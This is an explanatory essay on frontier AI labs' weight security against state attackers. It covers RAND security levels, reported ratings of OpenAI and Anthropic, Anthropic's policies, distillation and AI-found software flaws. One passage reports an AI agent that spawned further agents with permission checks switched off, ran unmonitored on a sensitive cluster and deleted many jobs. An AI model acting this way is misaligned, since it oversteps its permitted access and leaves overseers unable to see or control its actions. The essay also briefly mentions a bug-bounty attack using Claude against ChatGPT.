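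Neither the bomb nor the keys are a close match for model weights. A thief has to carry a bomb away, and its owner will notice, whereas a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. The bomb's design was easier to copy, and Soviet spies obtained it in 1945. The keys are a better comparison because they are digital, but like the keys that DasSarma discussed, they are tiny and can stay in a vault. Brundage thinks that good hardware and software could protect weights in a similar way, by letting only approved traffic in and out. The closest thing in RAND's benchmarks is the sealed device proposed for SL5, and even that would not stop an intruder from misusing the model through its normal interface.

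Brundage's standard for success is that stealing the weights should cost much more than recreating them. Stuxnet reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they didn't already. By Epoch AI's estimates, no single run had reached that figure by July 2026. A state willing to spend a billion dollars on a theft could therefore train a comparable model instead, if it had the chips and the know-how. A state without the chips would still have a reason to steal, however much the theft cost.

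## How secure the leading companies are, and other routes to the same capabilities

In 2024 Ladish estimated that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and that reaching SL5 might take another five years of research. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level that should stop crime syndicates but not states.

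### The December 2026 ratings

The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the story. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since looked into how the two firms protect themselves, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

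Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about their precision, because outsiders can't see many of the things SL3 requires, such as limits on how many people may copy the weights. They could miss a control that exists or give credit for one that works badly. But whether Anthropic is at SL3 or just below it makes little difference to the argument about states, since SL3 would not be enough to stop them.

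Anthropic agrees with its critics that a state could steal its weights. Its August 2026 risk report covers weight security, and according to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days out of scope, and added that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner, consisting of an anonymously sourced rating, Rosen's judgement and this remark by Anthropic, a competitor.

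The exemption for insiders may explain part of Anthropic's rating. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. Anthropic's own standard originally exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but in May 2025 the company extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic 2026), the change that Greenblatt criticised. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's standard in full and still fall short of SL3, although it is only a guess that the assessors marked Anthropic down for this.

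Anthropic has adopted several of the measures that Nevo's team recommended. The ten controls it lists in the August report include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run. It redacted its caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six. The redactions hide weak points from attackers but also prevent the public from judging how strict the controls are. The limits on outgoing data may protect less than they seem to, since researchers found in 2026 that a thief could compress weights enough to make theft easier to hide.

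The same report describes two incidents that show some of the gaps. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had reached the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

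In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic was not monitoring any of them, and found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. This was not an attempted theft, but a hijacked agent might have gone just as unnoticed. RAND's SL3 limits the number of people who can work with the weights, so a company that gives agents its employees' permissions has to include those agents in the count.

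The companies are also preparing for spies who turn up in person. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times article cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community to monitor its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

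Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. RAND's team had listed placing a trained agent among job candidates as one of the few methods that criminals probably couldn't use. Not every false applicant works for a state or wants the weights, but the company evidently no longer considers infiltration through hiring a remote possibility.

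### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. It recommends the same for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including work on AI itself.

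These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. For itself, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which leave out capable states. It also promises to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and it announced in April that the projects had begun. (By July the policy had reached version 3.4.)

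The recommendation for models that automate research also has a gap. Anthropic wants developers of such models to make a strong case that theft, even by thieves backed by a top state, would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. But RAND designed SL4 against the routine operations of top states, and a state is unlikely to treat stealing such a model as routine. Anthropic says that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, and that members of the regime need not count as threats to each other. Until the top states join such a regime, though, the strongest plausible attacker is a top state, and SL5 is the level RAND designed against a top state's highest-priority operations.

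Earlier, stricter versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible".

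RAND had written that about SL5, not SL4, to urge companies to start early, while Anthropic used it to explain why it would not promise to get there on its own. This is probably the clearest case of the fatalists' argument affecting what a company does, though Anthropic still considers strong security worth pursuing.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is an attempt to turn RAND's top security level into a written standard. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can yet stop capable states, none has built a system that meets the standard.

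Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access, all of which could slow model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These are much the same measures that jbash predicted companies would never adopt.

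Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would solve part of the competitive problem because American rivals would have to obey it too, but a company could still fall behind foreign ones. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and provide specialist help, which would help companies defend against methods that only intelligence agencies know about.

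### Copying a model through its answers

Someone could accept that strong security is possible and still think it a waste, because the capabilities will spread by other routes. The security engineer Alec Muffett makes a similar argument in an essay comparing model weights to Unix source code, cryptography and copied music, which all spread widely despite attempts to control them.

The comparisons aren't equally good. Record companies sold music to millions of people, any of whom could copy it, and AT&T licensed the source code of its Unix operating system to universities, where many people could read it. Those cases resemble the leaks of Llama and Miqu, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet does not give its customers the file. Cryptography spread largely as ideas, so it is a better guide to what will happen to research know-how. However, someone who understands how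 to train a frontier model still needs the chips and the money, whereas a programmer who understood a cipher could write the software at home.

A customer without a model's weights can save its answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it is like taping a song off the radio instead of getting the record. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

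People disagree about how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

RAND's measures for protecting weights do little against distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they lead to a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills. If each transcript contains 10,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, 10,000 transcripts come to 400 megabytes, or 0.04% of the size of a one-terabyte model. RAND's example of a yearly output limit for SL4 would allow more than a hundred times that amount.

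Companies therefore need separate defences. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text an agent writes between actions. To test these defences, it trained other models on transcripts from its service. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results in biology were mixed. At the time, the defences covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

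Muffett is right that a company can't keep a capability to itself just by guarding the weights. But a distilled model may lag behind the original, and training it takes time and chips. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model's full capabilities immediately and needs only enough chips to run it.

Anthropic's models illustrate the difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 so capable at cyberattacks that it offered the model by invitation only, through a programme for securing important software. It then publicly released Fable 5, which has the same weights behind more extensive filters. Someone who stole those weights would have all the capabilities of Mythos 5, while a customer who distils Fable 5 can train only on the answers that pass its filters.

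Stolen weights are worth little to a thief if an equally good model is free to download. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3 is already a freely available equal of Mythos 5, but this is an opinion offered without measurements. If it is correct, protecting Mythos 5 from theft achieves much less.

Anthropic expects that better defences against distillation will make stealing weights more attractive. As companies check customers more carefully and reveal less in their models' answers, an attacker who wants an unrestricted model has fewer other ways to get one. A company that defends only against distillation could therefore push some attackers towards stealing the weights.

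### Stealing the know-how

A state with enough chips could also steal a company's research and train its own model. Limits on outgoing data do little to stop this kind of theft. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors against such research, compared with the 38 that Nevo's team had listed against weights. They also defined another five security levels for protecting research.

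Know-how can be dangerous even without the model. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. American authorities also said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Securing the weights would not prevent this kind of loss, because a state that learned of the discoveries could in theory use them to decrypt messages it had already collected, without the model that made them.

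Know-how is a slower route to a model than stealing the weights. It can save a rival years of failed experiments, but the rival still has to gather the data, run the training and fix what goes wrong. A state may have too few chips to train a model but could probably find enough to run a stolen copy. So the spread of know-how is a weaker reason to give up on securing the weights than it first appears.

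### AI that finds software flaws

When RAND's team scored the classes of attacker in 2024, few attackers other than states had a steady supply of zero-days. AI is making zero-days easier to find. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic described two Chinese undergraduates whose automated operation produced more than a dozen potential zero-days in a month. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

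Two students would normally belong near the bottom of RAND's scale. A dozen potential flaws don't necessarily give attackers a way into an AI company, since many may be unusable or in software the company doesn't run. But if operations like the students' become common, a company that stays at SL3 will stop fewer of the groups SL3 was meant to stop, unless RAND revises the benchmarks.

States can use the same tools. American officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If they are right, the fatalists' argument is supported by another case of a state breaking into organisations with far more practice at secrecy than any AI company.

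Defenders benefit too, because they can search their own software for flaws and fix what they find. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes how someone in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. Such programmes are meant to tell companies about weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A state may have spent years collecting zero-days, and a thorough search by defenders could make many of them useless.

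It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders have the advantage if they get the best models first and install the fixes quickly. More than 100 signatories of an open letter in August 2026 warned of a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Anthropic expects models to improve faster than defences do. Fixing software also does not stop a bribed employee or a spy who applies for a job, so a state that ran out of zero-days would still have other ways to reach the weights.
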